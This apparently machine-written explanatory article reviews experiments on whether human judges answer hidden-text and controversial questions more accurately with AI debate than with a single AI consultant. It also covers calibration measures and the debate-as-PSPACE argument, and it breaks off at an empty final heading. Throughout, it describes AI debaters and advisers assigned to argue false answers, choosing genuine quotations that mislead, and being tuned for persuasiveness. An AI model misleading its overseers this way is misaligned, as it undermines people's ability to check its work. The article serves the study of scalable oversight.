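# How accurately people judge AI debates and AI-written critiques

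## What do these experiments measure?

AI debate and AI-written critique are two ways to help a person judge an AI system's work when they cannot easily check it alone. In a debate, two debaters (people in some early studies, language models in most later ones) argue for opposing answers to a question, and a person called the judge chooses between the answers. A critique is a written claim that a piece of work has a particular flaw, such as "the summary leaves out the second arrest" or "this function crashes on an empty list". Both belong to a field called scalable oversight, which studies how people can supervise systems that know more than they do.

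Suppose an AI system honestly reports one of its goals, such as keeping a hospital's waiting lists short, and a second AI system objects that the goal has a dangerous implication. A person must decide whether the objection is right. The person may lack the expertise to work out the goal's consequences, and a well-written objection may still be wrong. Nobody knows the correct answer, so an experimenter cannot count how often people in this position decide correctly.

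Experimenters therefore work with easier questions whose answers they already know. They keep the correct answer, called the ground truth, from the judge and measure judge accuracy as the share of verdicts that match it. If the question is which of two characters in a story stole a ring, the ground truth is the thief's name. The judge must also be unable to look the answer up, because otherwise the judge wouldn't need the debaters' arguments. Most experimenters therefore create an information gap by letting only the debaters read the story.

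*Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes the hope behind this substitution. If non-experts with AI help can be as accurate as experts, then experts with the same help may correctly answer questions they could not answer alone. The speaker also notes that this reasoning doesn't account for people asking for something other than what they want, or being mistaken about what they want. Neither problem arises with a question about a stolen ring.

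Most of the stories come from *QuALITY*, a dataset by Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021). It has 6,737 multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of roughly 1,500 to 6,000 words. The researchers tested each question on people who had 40 seconds to skim or search the text and 5 more to answer, and on people with no time limit. On about half the questions, most of the timed readers answered wrongly. These questions make up the HARD subset, from which the debate experiments draw. The majority vote of three new readers with no time limit matched the official answer on 93.5% of all questions and 89.1% of the hard ones. Each question has four options, but debate experimenters usually keep only the right one and the most tempting wrong one.

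The dataset is an imperfect stand-in for an adviser smarter than humans. Bowman (2023) notes in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* that if debaters quote for long enough, the judge can read the whole story and ignore the debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), who used language models as judges in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, expect the gap between people and advanced AI to include reasoning and creativity as well as knowledge, so withholding a text from the judge imitates only part of it.

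One of the easier QuALITY questions is about what a character named Russell fears most. The right answer is being lost and alone, and one wrong answer is living forever. In a debate, one debater defends each answer with short quotations, and the judge chooses after reading both sides. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) introduced consultancy as a comparison, in which a single adviser argues for an answer chosen at random, so half the time the adviser argues for living forever. *Open consultancy* (Roger, 2024) proposed a version, called open consultancy, in which the adviser chooses which answer to defend. A model that has read the story will usually choose correctly, and the hard part for the judge is noticing when it hasn't.

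### The claim behind debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems. Two agents see a question, each states an answer, they take turns making short statements, and a human judge names the winner. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so training strengthens whatever wins. The proposal depends on the claim that refuting a lie in this game is easier than getting away with one. They left it to experiments to show in which settings that is true.

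Their best illustration is arithmetic. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below some enormous number, and the judge cannot count them. She must also give the count for the lower half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must also be false. Bob points to that half, Alice splits it again, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests. Bob has to know where the lie is but doesn't have to explain the whole count, and the judge has to check only that one number.

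The general version treats the judge as a procedure H that reads a question q and some statements, then returns yes or no in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the question. A lone adviser can settle questions of the form ∃x H(q, x), meaning that there exists a statement x that the judge can verify. A debate with one reply can settle questions of the form ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), meaning that there exists a statement x that survives every possible reply y. Each further turn adds another "there exists" or "for every". With perfect players and a polynomial number of turns, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A lone adviser can settle only problems in NP, the class whose answers can be checked in polynomial time.

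Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it assumes very capable players. The honest debater may have to simulate an AI system for an exponential number of steps. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) introduced new rules for the game that reduce this to a polynomial number.

Debate also assumes a lot of the judge, as the 2018 proposal acknowledges. The judge must be willing to give up a false belief held before the debate, even when the refutation uses premises that both debaters accept and the judge does not. The judge must also understand the point that finally decides the disagreement, though some arguments may never narrow to a single point. One exposed falsehood has to count against a debater even if their other points were persuasive, which is not how most audiences score an argument. Finally, the judge's opinion has to settle.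 If every new statement reverses it, the debate has not worked, and an experimenter can detect this by asking for the judge's opinion after each turn.

Debate also requires visible evidence. For example, nobody can usefully debate whether a coin landed heads if the coin stays hidden. The later experiments therefore let debaters show the judge quotations that software has checked against the text.

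The proposal included only one formal experiment, in which the judge was not a human but an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. With random pixels, the classifier named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest program took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the games. As in most later work, the experimenters forced one side to lie. Under the proposal itself, both agents may defend the same answer, in the hope that both would tell the truth after enough training.

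### What an accuracy figure is worth

If judges who read debates answer 70% of two-answer questions correctly, whether that is good depends on how accurate other ways of answering would be. The figures in this table are invented.

| Who answers | Accuracy | What 70% with debate amounts to |
|---|---|---|
| A coin | 50% | 20 points better |
| The judge alone, without arguments or text | 55% | 15 points better |
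| The judge with one adviser, who is wrong half the time | 64% | 6 points better |
| The model alone, answering directly | 85% | 15 points worse |
| The judge with the full text | 92% | 22 points worse |

Whether the judges' 70% accuracy with debate counts as a success depends on the baseline. Debate improves on the judge alone, closing about two-fifths of the gap to the accuracy the judge could reach with access to the text. But the model alone is right 85% of the time, so judges would have done better by copying its answer without reading any arguments. This failure matters less if the model might be lying, because then a supervisor can't count on its 85% accuracy.

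The real anchors are less tidy than those in the table. People who see only a question and its two answers can sometimes beat chance. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), they reached 60%, so that experiment's gains should be measured from 60%, not 50%. Michael and colleagues put the ceiling at about 92.5%, because their debaters, who had read the stories, thought some of the official answers were disputable or wrong.

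Kenton and colleagues would consider it strong evidence for debate if judges were clearly more accurate with a debate than on their own, or even as accurate as judges who have the article. They consider it weaker evidence if debate beats consultancy, since a consultant who is wrong half the time is easy to beat.

The accuracy expected by chance depends on the base rate, so it is not always 50%. The base rate is the share of judged cases that have the feature people are looking for. If one criticism in ten is sound, a person who rejects every criticism is right 90% of the time but identifies none of the sound ones.

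### Confidence as well as correctness

A judge who is right 70% of the time can still be useful if the judge knows which verdicts are shaky. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the rate of being right: a well-calibrated judge who says "80%" a hundred times is right about eighty times. The Brier score takes the probability a judge gave to the chosen answer, subtracts 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, squares the result and averages over all verdicts. Lower is better. Here are two judges who each get seven answers out of ten right:

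Always 90% confident: (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) ÷ 10 = 0.25
Always 70% confident: (7 × 0.3² + 3 × 0.7²) ÷ 10 = 0.21

A judge who says "50%" every time also scores 0.25, so the overconfident judge, who is right 70% of the time, does no better on this measure.

Khan and colleagues interpret their debate judges' lower Brier scores as a sign of better calibration. But the score also falls when a judge is right more often, so a lower score alone doesn't show better calibration. Michael and colleagues used a more direct measure, expected calibration error. They sorted verdicts into ten-point confidence bands, took the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more verdicts. The 90% judge above has an error of 0.20, and the 70% judge has an error of zero.

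They also scored their judges by the base-2 logarithm of the probability placed on the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who says "50%" and stops at once scores −1. Judges of human consultants were right about three times in four but averaged −1.24, lower than if they had always stopped at once with 50%. Bowman would rather have a judge stay at 50% than be talked into a verdict, and he accepts many unresolved debates if the resolved ones are correct.

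### An adviser who is wrong half the time

Consultancy's odd rule exists for a reason. Write r for the share of cases in which the adviser is right, a for the share of right advice that the judge accepts, and b for the share of wrong advice that the judge rejects. Then

accuracy = r × a + (1 − r) × b

When r is one half, a judge who believes all the advice or none of it scores exactly 50%, so any score above that comes from telling good advice from bad. The rule also produces enough wrong advice to study separately, which can reveal differences that an average would hide. Michael and colleagues found that human advisers arguing for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time. With GPT-4 as the adviser, judges did better when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%), apparently because its false arguments were weak and judges caught them.

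The half-and-half rule doesn't show how a judge behaves with an adviser who is usually right. Under that rule, a judge who accepts 95% of right advice and rejects only 20% of wrong advice would score 57.5%, which makes the weakness obvious. In Kenton and colleagues' experiments on questions about texts, the adviser chose its own answer and was right 88% of the time. With that adviser, the same judge would score 86%, which looks excellent, but would still miss four out of five errors and do slightly worse than the adviser alone.

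Researchers disagree about which version of consultancy to run. Roger argues that open consultancy is a tougher and more informative comparison for debate, provided that training rewards the adviser for being convincing and that truth is easier to argue for than falsehood. One of the debate experimenters replied in defense of assigning the adviser's side by coin toss. If a model is right 90% of the time, a judge who always defers to it will also be right 90% of the time without any supervision, which makes differences between supervision methods hard to see. Another commenter doubted that truth is easier to argue for, because a competent arguer can make a plausible case that √3 is rational or that it is irrational, and a non-expert who reads only one of those cases may well accept it.

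A model that chooses which answer to defend tends to be wrong on hard questions, whereas a coin flip assigns wrong answers regardless of difficulty. Kenton and colleagues say this is the likely reason their model judges caught fewer errors in open consultancy, where the model chooses, than in assigned consultancy. If human judges are similar, experiments with assigned answers overstate how well they would catch an adviser's own mistakes.

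## Does debate help people judge questions about a text they have not read?

Researchers who tested this in 2022 found no benefit. Others who tested it in 2023 and 2024 found that judges were about ten points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, in which an adviser is wrong half the time. All of them used QuALITY stories and human judges. Better-run debates may explain part of the difference, but the later researchers also hid the story from judges entirely and used a different comparison. The 2022 researchers compared debate with showing judges the same evidence without arguments, which is harder to beat than consultancy.

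### Two experiments in which arguments did not help

Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 experienced freelance writers to read the stories. For each question, a writer defended an assigned answer, right or wrong, in at most 500 characters. The writer also picked one to three supporting snippets from the story, each up to 250 characters. Writers did not reply to each other's arguments. They earned a bonus whenever a judge picked their answer. The bonus was five times as large if that answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

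The judges were 194 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. They could open the whole story for only 90 seconds, and most of the stories were about 5,000 words long. Judges had the story alone, the story with the snippets, or the story with the snippets and both arguments. Clicking on a snippet took the judge to its place in the story. No judge saw the same question twice.

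Each question paired the right answer with a tempting wrong one. Some wrong answers had fooled most of the hurried readers who helped build QuALITY, some were those that careful readers had named as the best decoy, and about half fit both descriptions. The researchers reported accuracy separately for each group.

| Why the wrong answer was tempting | Story only | Story and snippets | Story, snippets and arguments |
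|---|---|---|---|
| It fooled hurried readers, and careful readers named it the best decoy | 68.0% | 73.3% | 71.7% |
| It fooled hurried readers only | 70.2% | 74.0% | 71.2% |
| Careful readers named it the best decoy, but it did not fool hurried ones | 62.5% | 72.3% | 67.7% |

Snippets of the text raised accuracy by roughly four to ten points. Accuracy was then two to five points lower when the arguments were added, but Parrish and colleagues claim only that the arguments had no clear effect, not that they did harm.

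Their follow-up survey may partly explain why. Judges who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who said they didn't, but reading the arguments made no such difference. Of the 91 people who answered, 21 had decided to ignore the arguments, some after finding them too misleading. Judges were also about 1.2 percentage points more likely to pick an answer for every ten extra words in its argument. Length was no guide to the right answer, since arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. The time limit was probably not the main problem, since a smaller group of judges did about equally well with arguments whether they had 60, 90 or 120 seconds.

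The remaining obvious possible explanation was that the two sides had not responded to each other's arguments, as they would in a real debate. The same group tested this in a second experiment, reported in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), by paying professional writers to rebut the existing arguments. One question was about the main concern of an alien ship that has captured some humans. The right answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A writer arguing against the wrong answer pointed out that the story never mentions any bounty hunters.

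This time the researchers kept only the 16 best-performing judges from a trial run of 32 people. They had five minutes for each judgment, again with the story available. They judged once after the opening arguments and again after the rebuttals, and they could abstain. After the rebuttals, they were right 72.2% of the time, wrong 20.7%, and abstained the rest of the time. With the snippets but no arguments, they were right 74.8% of the time and wrong 17.5%.

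The researchers then changed the payments so that judges were better off abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure. Judges abstained far more often and made fewer mistakes, but the share of wrong verdicts was still about the same with arguments (13.3%) as without (13.7%). None of the differences between judging with and without arguments was statistically significant. With so few judges, a small benefit could easily have gone undetected, but there was no sign of one in the results.

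Bad writing doesn't seem to explain this result. The researchers read all the arguments for four stories and gave them average marks above 7 out of 10, with slightly higher marks for arguments for the correct answer. At least 85% of the rebuttals addressed the argument they were supposed to rebut. The researchers were more worried about the questions. Some, such as those about a story's mood, had two defensible answers, one better than the other, so a debater could argue well for the weaker answer without lying.

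### Hiding the story from the judge

A year later, Michael and colleagues let judges see only the parts of the story that debaters quoted, but for as long as they liked. Nineteen people took part, switching between debating and judging. Twelve were undergraduates on New York University's debate team, six were members of the research team, and one was a master's student with experience of Jewish legal argument.

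The judge began each debate by stating a probability for each answer. In 91% of debates this was between 45% and 55%, so the judges started with almost no idea which answer was right. The debaters wrote their opening statements without seeing each other's. Before each later round the judge could ask questions, demand evidence or explain what was still unclear. The judge decided when to stop, and lost a few points for every extra round. Each debater could write 750 characters per turn, of which 250 could be quotations. In consultancy the single adviser had double those limits, so that a round contained as much material as a round of debate. The website held back each speech until both were ready, because the debater defending the wrong answer often took longer to write.

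The researchers also ran debates and consultancies with GPT-4, then the leading language model, in place of the human experts. The judges were human throughout.

| Who argued | Sessions | Judge accuracy | Average rounds | New quoted characters per round | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people (debate) | 154 | 84% | 2.7 | 362 | 0.11 |
| One person (consultancy) | 96 | 74% | 4.0 | 402 | 0.17 |
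| Two copies of GPT-4 (debate) | 87 | 78% | 3.8 | 127 | 0.16 |
| One copy of GPT-4 (consultancy) | 76 | 80% | 4.2 | 169 | 0.17 |

With human experts, debate beat consultancy by ten points. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in 25. That calculation treats every session as independent, although the same people judged many sessions and many questions shared a story. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies only in June, when some judges already had months of practice, which if anything should have helped consultancy.

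The debates were also 68% as long as the consultancies. By the end of an average debate, the judge had seen 3.5% of the story, which answers Bowman's worry about unlimited quoting. Debaters quoted slightly less per round than lone advisers did. Michael and colleagues suggest that a judge has no reason to believe a lone adviser's unsupported claim, so the adviser has to keep producing evidence, whereas a debater's claim becomes more believable if an opponent who has read the story fails to refute it.

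Judges of human debates had the lowest calibration error of the four groups, but they were still overconfident at the top of the scale. When they reported 95% confidence or more, they were right 88% of the time. Human debates were also the only sessions in which the average score (−0.89) was better than the −1 a judge would get by saying "50%" and stopping at once.

With GPT-4 arguing, debate had no advantage. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new material per round as the human debaters, and 35% of what it quoted in debates was a repeat of something already shown, compared with 3% for people. Judges gave it 1.6 out of 5 for engaging with its opponent's arguments. (The human debaters got only 2.5, so this was not a group of easily impressed judges.)

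The researchers labelled what went wrong in every human session where the judge chose the wrong answer, often giving a session more than one label. In 46% of the misjudged debates, the honest debater had failed to use an important piece of evidence. In 38%, the judge had overlooked a clear argument. In a third, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after changing sides, so neither debater could respond to the judge's final reasoning. In 52% of the misjudged consultancy sessions, the adviser was defending the wrong answer and the judge never got the adviser to reveal the passage that would have shown it. This was the most common failure in consultancy, and it could not occur in a debate.

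Michael and colleagues find this pattern encouraging because better debaters should make fewer mistakes when arguing the honest side. But they acknowledge that better debaters also lie better. The inference isn't safe, because an experimenter cannot easily see the dishonest arguments that nobody thought of. Judges can evidently do much better than the average, since the two best got all 36 of their human debates right.

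### How a verified quote exposes a false claim

A debater who has read a story the judge can't see could make up a different one in which the wrong answer is right, and the judge would have no way of knowing. The later experiments prevent this by using software to check quotations. The alien ship from the second 2022 experiment can serve as an example, except that the judge now can't open the story.

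1. The debater for the wrong answer claims that the ship's masters are bounty hunters. As evidence, this debater quotes the ship's machine saying that its masters will be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged.
2. The software removes punctuation and capital letters and searches the story for exactly those words. It finds them and marks the quotation as verified. An invented line about a bounty would have no match, and the judge would see it marked as unverified.
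3. The quotation is real and it fits the claim, so the judge may start to lean towards bounty hunters. But it fits any master who wants undamaged humans.
4. The opposing debater, who has the whole story, looks for a line that fits the claim badly and quotes the machine again: "My masters merely wish to question and examine you." The software verifies this too.
5. The judge doesn't trust either debater, and doesn't need to. Both sentences are certainly in the story, and the second one sounds much less like bounty hunters.
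6. The judge asks for a line that mentions bounty hunters. A debater who wants to win would have quoted one already, so the failure to produce it is evidence as well.

The software checks only that the quoted words appear in the text. It does not check whether a speaker in the story is joking or lying, or whether the next sentence contradicts the quotation. If a quotation misleads, someone who has read the text has to point it out, and a lone adviser defending a wrong answer has no reason to. Verified quotations therefore help a judge less in consultancy than in debate, because the adviser's quotations may all be genuine but chosen to mislead.

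Khan and colleagues used exact matching to verify quotations in debates between language models, and told their judges to believe only verified quotations. Of the 16 judges who later filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotes when deciding.

### Debaters chosen for persuasiveness

Khan and colleagues replaced the human debaters with GPT-4-Turbo, a 2023 model, and found that debate had an advantage, which Michael and colleagues had not found with GPT-4. They recruited 30 judges through an annotation company and kept 21. They selected judges for agreement with each other and the quality of their explanations, not for accuracy. In the main test, these judges gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions. Every session had three rounds and at most 900 words.

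Judges were right 88% of the time with debate and 78% with consultancy. People who saw only the question and the two answers were right 60% of the time, but that figure comes from a separate experiment with 24 other questions, so debate's 28-point gain over no help is approximate. The ten-point lead over consultancy is more reliable because both used the same judges and questions. Michael and colleagues found the same lead with human debaters.

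In half of the formats the judge could question the models between rounds, and in the other half the judge only read a finished transcript. Accuracy in debates was identical either way, which surprised the researchers. Judges in debates tended to be underconfident, but they were right more often when they were more confident. In transcript-only debates, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. Combining six judges' verdicts on the same debate, weighted by confidence, raised accuracy to as much as 98%.

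In 67% of the misjudged debates, the debater defending the right answer chose quotations poorly, often missing a line that would have settled the question. In 74% of the misjudged consultancies, the judge couldn't get the key evidence from the adviser.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* also reports that judges chose the correct answer more often when the debaters were more persuasive. This result needs some care because most of the evidence for it comes from judges that were language models. To make a debater more persuasive, the researchers had it write several versions of each argument, up to 32. A second model, which had not seen the story, estimated how likely each version was to persuade a judge, and the debater used the version with the highest estimate. This procedure does not require knowing which answer is right.

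They then ran a tournament among 20 such debaters and rated them on the Elo scale, which chess players use. A rating predicts how often one player beats another:

expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

The human judges saw a debater with a rating of 141, GPT-4-Turbo choosing from 16 versions. It should win about 76% of the time against GPT-3.5, which also chose from 16 versions and had a rating of −60.

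The researchers also rated each debater separately for the debates in which it had the right answer and those in which it had the wrong one. More persuasive debaters had a bigger advantage when they were right, so the model judge was more often correct when two copies of a persuasive debater argued against each other. With a single adviser, selection for persuasiveness helped more when the adviser was wrong, and the judge's accuracy fell.

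Khan and colleagues ran the one direct test with human judges, collecting 519 verdicts on 32 questions. They used two lower-rated debaters, the GPT-3.5 version and a version of Claude 2.1 with a rating of 79. People were less accurate judging debates between copies of these models than between copies of GPT-4-Turbo. This agrees with the trend but supports it only weakly, because accuracy was almost the same for the two weaker debaters even though their ratings are further apart than those of Claude 2.1 and GPT-4-Turbo. Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and models.

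The comparison changes the underlying model as well as the effort put into persuasion, and GPT-4-Turbo may be better at finding the right line in a long story. In the debates with model judges, stronger debaters used more and longer verified quotations, so Elo ratings of persuasiveness partly measure skill with evidence. That skill would naturally favor the truth, but this doesn't show that charm or fluency would too.

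### Why the result changed

Nobody has taken the 2022 set-up and changed one thing at a time, so the explanations can only be weighed against each other.

Extra turns probably explain little. The second 2022 experiment added rebuttals, and nothing improved. Khan and colleagues varied the number of rounds in debates judged by models and got the best accuracy after one or two. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) similarly reports equal accuracy for one-turn and two-turn debates between trained models.

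The threat of an opponent's reply may matter more than the reply itself. Michael and colleagues argue that their debates could always go on for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure even if the judge stopped early. The one-turn experiments with trained models offer some support for this. Models trained to beat an opponent left judges better informed than models trained as lone advisers, even when neither kind could reply.

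The debaters' skill is an explanation with better evidence, since judges did worse with weaker debaters in both of the later studies. But the 2022 writers were capable professionals, and the results with AI models also complicate this explanation. Khan and colleagues' first trial with human judges used an ordinary GPT-4 with no selection for persuasiveness, and Michael and colleagues had found no benefit from debate with the same kind of model. Across that trial and the later ones with GPT-4 models, judges were right in 86% to 92% of transcript-only debates, and debate beat consultancy wherever the researchers ran both. The two groups used different prompts, questions and judges, and those differences were apparently enough to change the result.

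Access to quotations and practice at judging don't explain very well why some studies found a benefit from debate and others found none. The 2022 judges also had quotations, and could click to see where each one appeared in the text. Practice helps a bit, as the Mechanical Turk judges improved by about four points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The later judges had weeks or months of practice, which may explain some of their high accuracy, but it cannot explain debate's lead over consultancy because the same people judged both.

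The later studies used better questions. Michael et al. and Khan et al. kept only those on which every careful reader had agreed, which removes many cases where both answers are defensible.

The change of comparison matters most for interpreting the positive results. In the first 2022 experiment, judges with snippets and arguments were between one and five percentage points more accurate than judges with the story alone. The researchers could have reported a modest success for debate if they had made only that comparison. The snippets-only condition showed that the gain came from the snippets rather than the arguments.

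Neither of the later studies tested human judges on the quotations alone, so neither contradicts the 2022 finding that arguments add nothing to well-chosen evidence. Khan and colleagues did run this test with a model as the judge. Its accuracy was highest with quotations alone, lower with quotations and arguments together, and lowest with arguments alone, because free prose gave the debater with the wrong answer more room to mislead. This is close to the 2022 result with Mechanical Turk workers.

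An opponent probably still helps by bringing out evidence that the other side would like to hide. In all of these experiments, two people or models with opposite aims picked the quotations, and judges do worse in consultancy, where only one side picks them. We don't yet know whether the surrounding argument also helps human judges. An inexpensive test would be to delete everything except the verified quotations from existing debates and give those quotations to new judges.

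Hiding the story is probably the largest single reason the later judges gained more from debate. Judges who can't open the story have to use the debate, whereas those who can open it can ignore the debaters and search for the answer, as Michael and colleagues suspect the 2022 judges did. The later judges did not gain more merely because they started from a much lower level. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 60% of the time without the story or a debate, compared with 63% to 70% for people who had 90 seconds to skim the story.

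### When nothing is hidden

The main limit on the positive results is that they come from experiments that hid the story from the judge. Hiding it guarantees that the debaters know something the judge doesn't, and they can often show it by quoting a sentence or two. The results may not extend to experts whose advantage lies in reasoning, because those experts may have no single line to quote.

Khan and colleagues chose the hidden-text design after trying others. They first had GPT-4 judge debates between copies of itself on ten sets of ordinary test questions, with no text hidden from the judge. On nine of the ten, the judge did worse than a single model answering without a debate. They then had a weaker model, Claude 2, judge debates between copies of GPT-4, and again saw no improvement. On very hard science questions, the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case for either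 answer. The researchers did little training or tuning for these tests, and they expected the weaker-judge version to be worth repeating with later models.

Kenton and colleagues made the broadest comparison of this kind in 2024, with language models as both debaters and judges. Besides questions about hidden texts, they used problems in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images, where the judge saw everything the debaters saw and its only disadvantage was being a weaker model. Debate beat assigned consultancy on every type of task. Compared with the judge answering alone, however, debate clearly helped only on the hidden-text questions, and the results elsewhere were mixed.

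A model judge can often solve a mathematics problem by itself, and a debate may then only distract it. Many people can't solve such problems, so these results may not carry over to them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested human judges without a hidden text, using Claude Opus 4.5 to argue about unfamiliar scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while a single adviser produced no gain. Accuracy after the debate was still well below the 88% that judges reached when the debaters could quote from a story. Unlike the judges in the story debates, these judges did not come to the question with an open mind.

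## Does debate correct people who start with a wrong belief?

Debate sometimes corrects a wrong belief, but it seems to do more to keep people from abandoning a correct one. Carro and colleagues asked people about unfamiliar technologies. About a third of those who began with the wrong answer switched to the right one after reading a debate, and a single adviser corrected about as many. The clearest difference was among people who began with the right answer, 11% of whom gave it up after a debate, compared with 44% after hearing from a single adviser.

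In the hidden-story experiments, nearly everyone began undecided, so a rise in accuracy meant that people had learned something. Judges who start with an opinion can reach the same final accuracy either because the arguments corrected many of them or because many were already right and kept their answers. To distinguish these cases, experimenters have to record each judge's answer both before and after the arguments.

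### People with opinions about COVID-19

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people in the United States, some with mainstream views on COVID-19 and some with sceptical ones. Each person judged factual claims about the disease, then judged them again after hearing from AI advisers. The advisers were copies of GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The study included 448 debate sessions and 448 consultancy sessions.

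| | Right before | Right after | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 63.2% | 70.1% | 0.231 |
| Consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% | 0.335 |

The session counts imply that a ten-point gap in final accuracy would arise by chance less than 0.2% of the time if the sessions were independent. They weren't independent, because each person judged about 13 of them on average. But the repeated judgments would have to make the results about two and a half times as variable before chance became a plausible explanation.

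The Brier scores differ even more, by 0.10. After consultancy, people did worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always saying "50%". Accuracy accounts for only 0.03 of the difference, since a judge who always reported the group's true success rate would score 0.24 after consultancy and 0.21 after debate. The rest must come from how confident people were when they were right and when they were wrong.

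Judges' average accuracy barely changed in consultancy, but many judges changed their answers. When judges started with the right answer and the adviser, GPT-4o, argued for the wrong one, only 49.3% were still right at the end.

If half the advisers were wrong, as is usual in consultancy, judges abandoned a correct answer in about 16 of every 100 sessions. Overall accuracy fell by only 1.4 points, so judges must have moved from wrong to right in at least 14 of every 100. Many people therefore followed the adviser whether it was right or wrong. Rahman and colleagues report that judges abandoned correct answers less often after debate.

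In two language models' ratings of the conversations, debaters relied on conflicting evidence for about two-thirds of the claims, compared with about half for lone advisers. Both rarely appealed to emotion.

### Did the sceptics improve?

Debate's lead over consultancy was 15.2 points among people with mainstream views and 4.7 points among sceptics. The smaller figure compares sceptics who heard a debate with sceptics who heard one adviser. It doesn't measure how far anyone's views moved, although the abstract describes it as sceptics moving toward accurate views.

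The sceptics' 4.7-point gap between debate and consultancy may also be due to chance. The text gives p = 0.2, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about one time in five if the two were equally good. A figure caption gives p below 0.01, but the text's value is much more believable, because a 4.7-point gap would give a p-value of about 0.3 if sceptics made up half the sessions.

The paper's statistical models suggest that judges with mainstream views had more to gain from debate than sceptics mainly because they did so badly in consultancy, where they heard from a single adviser. After consultancy, the odds that a mainstream judge was right were only 0.70 times the odds for a sceptic. After debate, the two groups were about equally accurate. This explanation is uncertain because the difference between the groups could be chance (p = 0.13).

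The published version adds claims about climate change and reports that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10% across the two topics. The COVID-19 gap was ten points, so the lower figure is presumably for climate change.

### People with guesses about unfamiliar technology

Carro and colleagues chose ten topics on which most people would have only a weak opinion, such as mirror molecules, exascale computers and images of black holes. For each topic, they wrote a true and a false general statement, then ten narrower pairs. Judges first chose between the general statements. They then chose between two narrower ones and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, once before the arguments and once after.

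For one topic, supersonic aircraft, the false general statement was that nobody has built an aircraft that reliably reaches the speed of sound. The narrower question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, or paid for some research and gave up. In the debate, one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976, and the other replied that a government can't ban something that doesn't exist.

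That reply sounds desperate to anyone who remembers Concorde, partly because of the debate rules. Each debater had to keep its argument consistent with the general statement on its side, so the one arguing for the wrong answer often had to defend a very large falsehood as well. A debater might have been more convincing if it had been free to concede that Concorde existed.

Another weakness is that the researchers wrote the questions without having experts check them. One of the "true" statements is that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs. A well-informed person could reasonably dispute that, and the experiment would record them as holding a false belief.

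Each judge read only one debate, with three turns of up to 100 words per side. This makes the verdicts more independent than those on COVID-19, but the judges had no chance to improve with practice.

### How solid is the improvement?

The paper's title says that humans correct their judgments through debate. Accuracy in the debate group rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant change (p = 0.028) after correcting for the number of tests. With consultancy, accuracy fell from 51.25% to 48.75%. But the debate group started about ten points lower, which makes the two changes hard to compare.

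The counts here are calculated from the reported percentages and the group sizes in the appendix. In the debate group, 38 of 92 people were right before and 53 after. In the consultancy group, 41 of 80 were right before and 39 after. The comparisons below are calculated from those counts and are not tests that the researchers reported.

| Comparison | Difference | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
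| Accuracy after debate against a coin toss | 7.6 points | −3 to +17 | about 0.18 |
| Accuracy after debate against accuracy after consultancy | 8.9 points | −6 to +24 | about 0.3 |
| Change with debate against change with consultancy | 18.8 points | +2 to +36 | about 0.03 |

Debate's 57.6% does not differ reliably from chance or from consultancy's 48.75%. Debate does better only when the groups are compared on how much they changed, and that result depends on the debate group's low starting point. The ten-point difference between the groups at the start could be luck (p is about 0.2). The consultancy group also included more people who held the true general belief, 60% compared with 51%.

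Of the 54 people who began with the wrong answer, 19 switched, compared with only 4 of the 38 who began with the right one. If everyone had simply guessed again, people would have been equally likely to abandon a right answer and a wrong one, and a difference this large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. Guessing again therefore doesn't explain the result, even though it would move a group that starts below 50% up toward 50%.

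The paper's headline result leaves out another 232 people who read the same kind of debate and answered the same kind of question before going on to a group discussion. Counting everyone, 157 of 324 judges were right before reading a debate and 190 were right afterwards, a rise from 48.5% to 58.6%. The final figure is reliably better than chance (p is about 0.002 if the judges are independent). The low starting accuracy in the headline result also nearly disappears in the larger group, so ten points is a better estimate of the gain than sixteen. Debate's lead over consultancy is still uncertain (p is about 0.1), mostly because only 80 people tried consultancy.

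### Who changed their minds

Grouping the judges by their first answer shows where debate and consultancy differ. These counts are also calculated from the published percentages.

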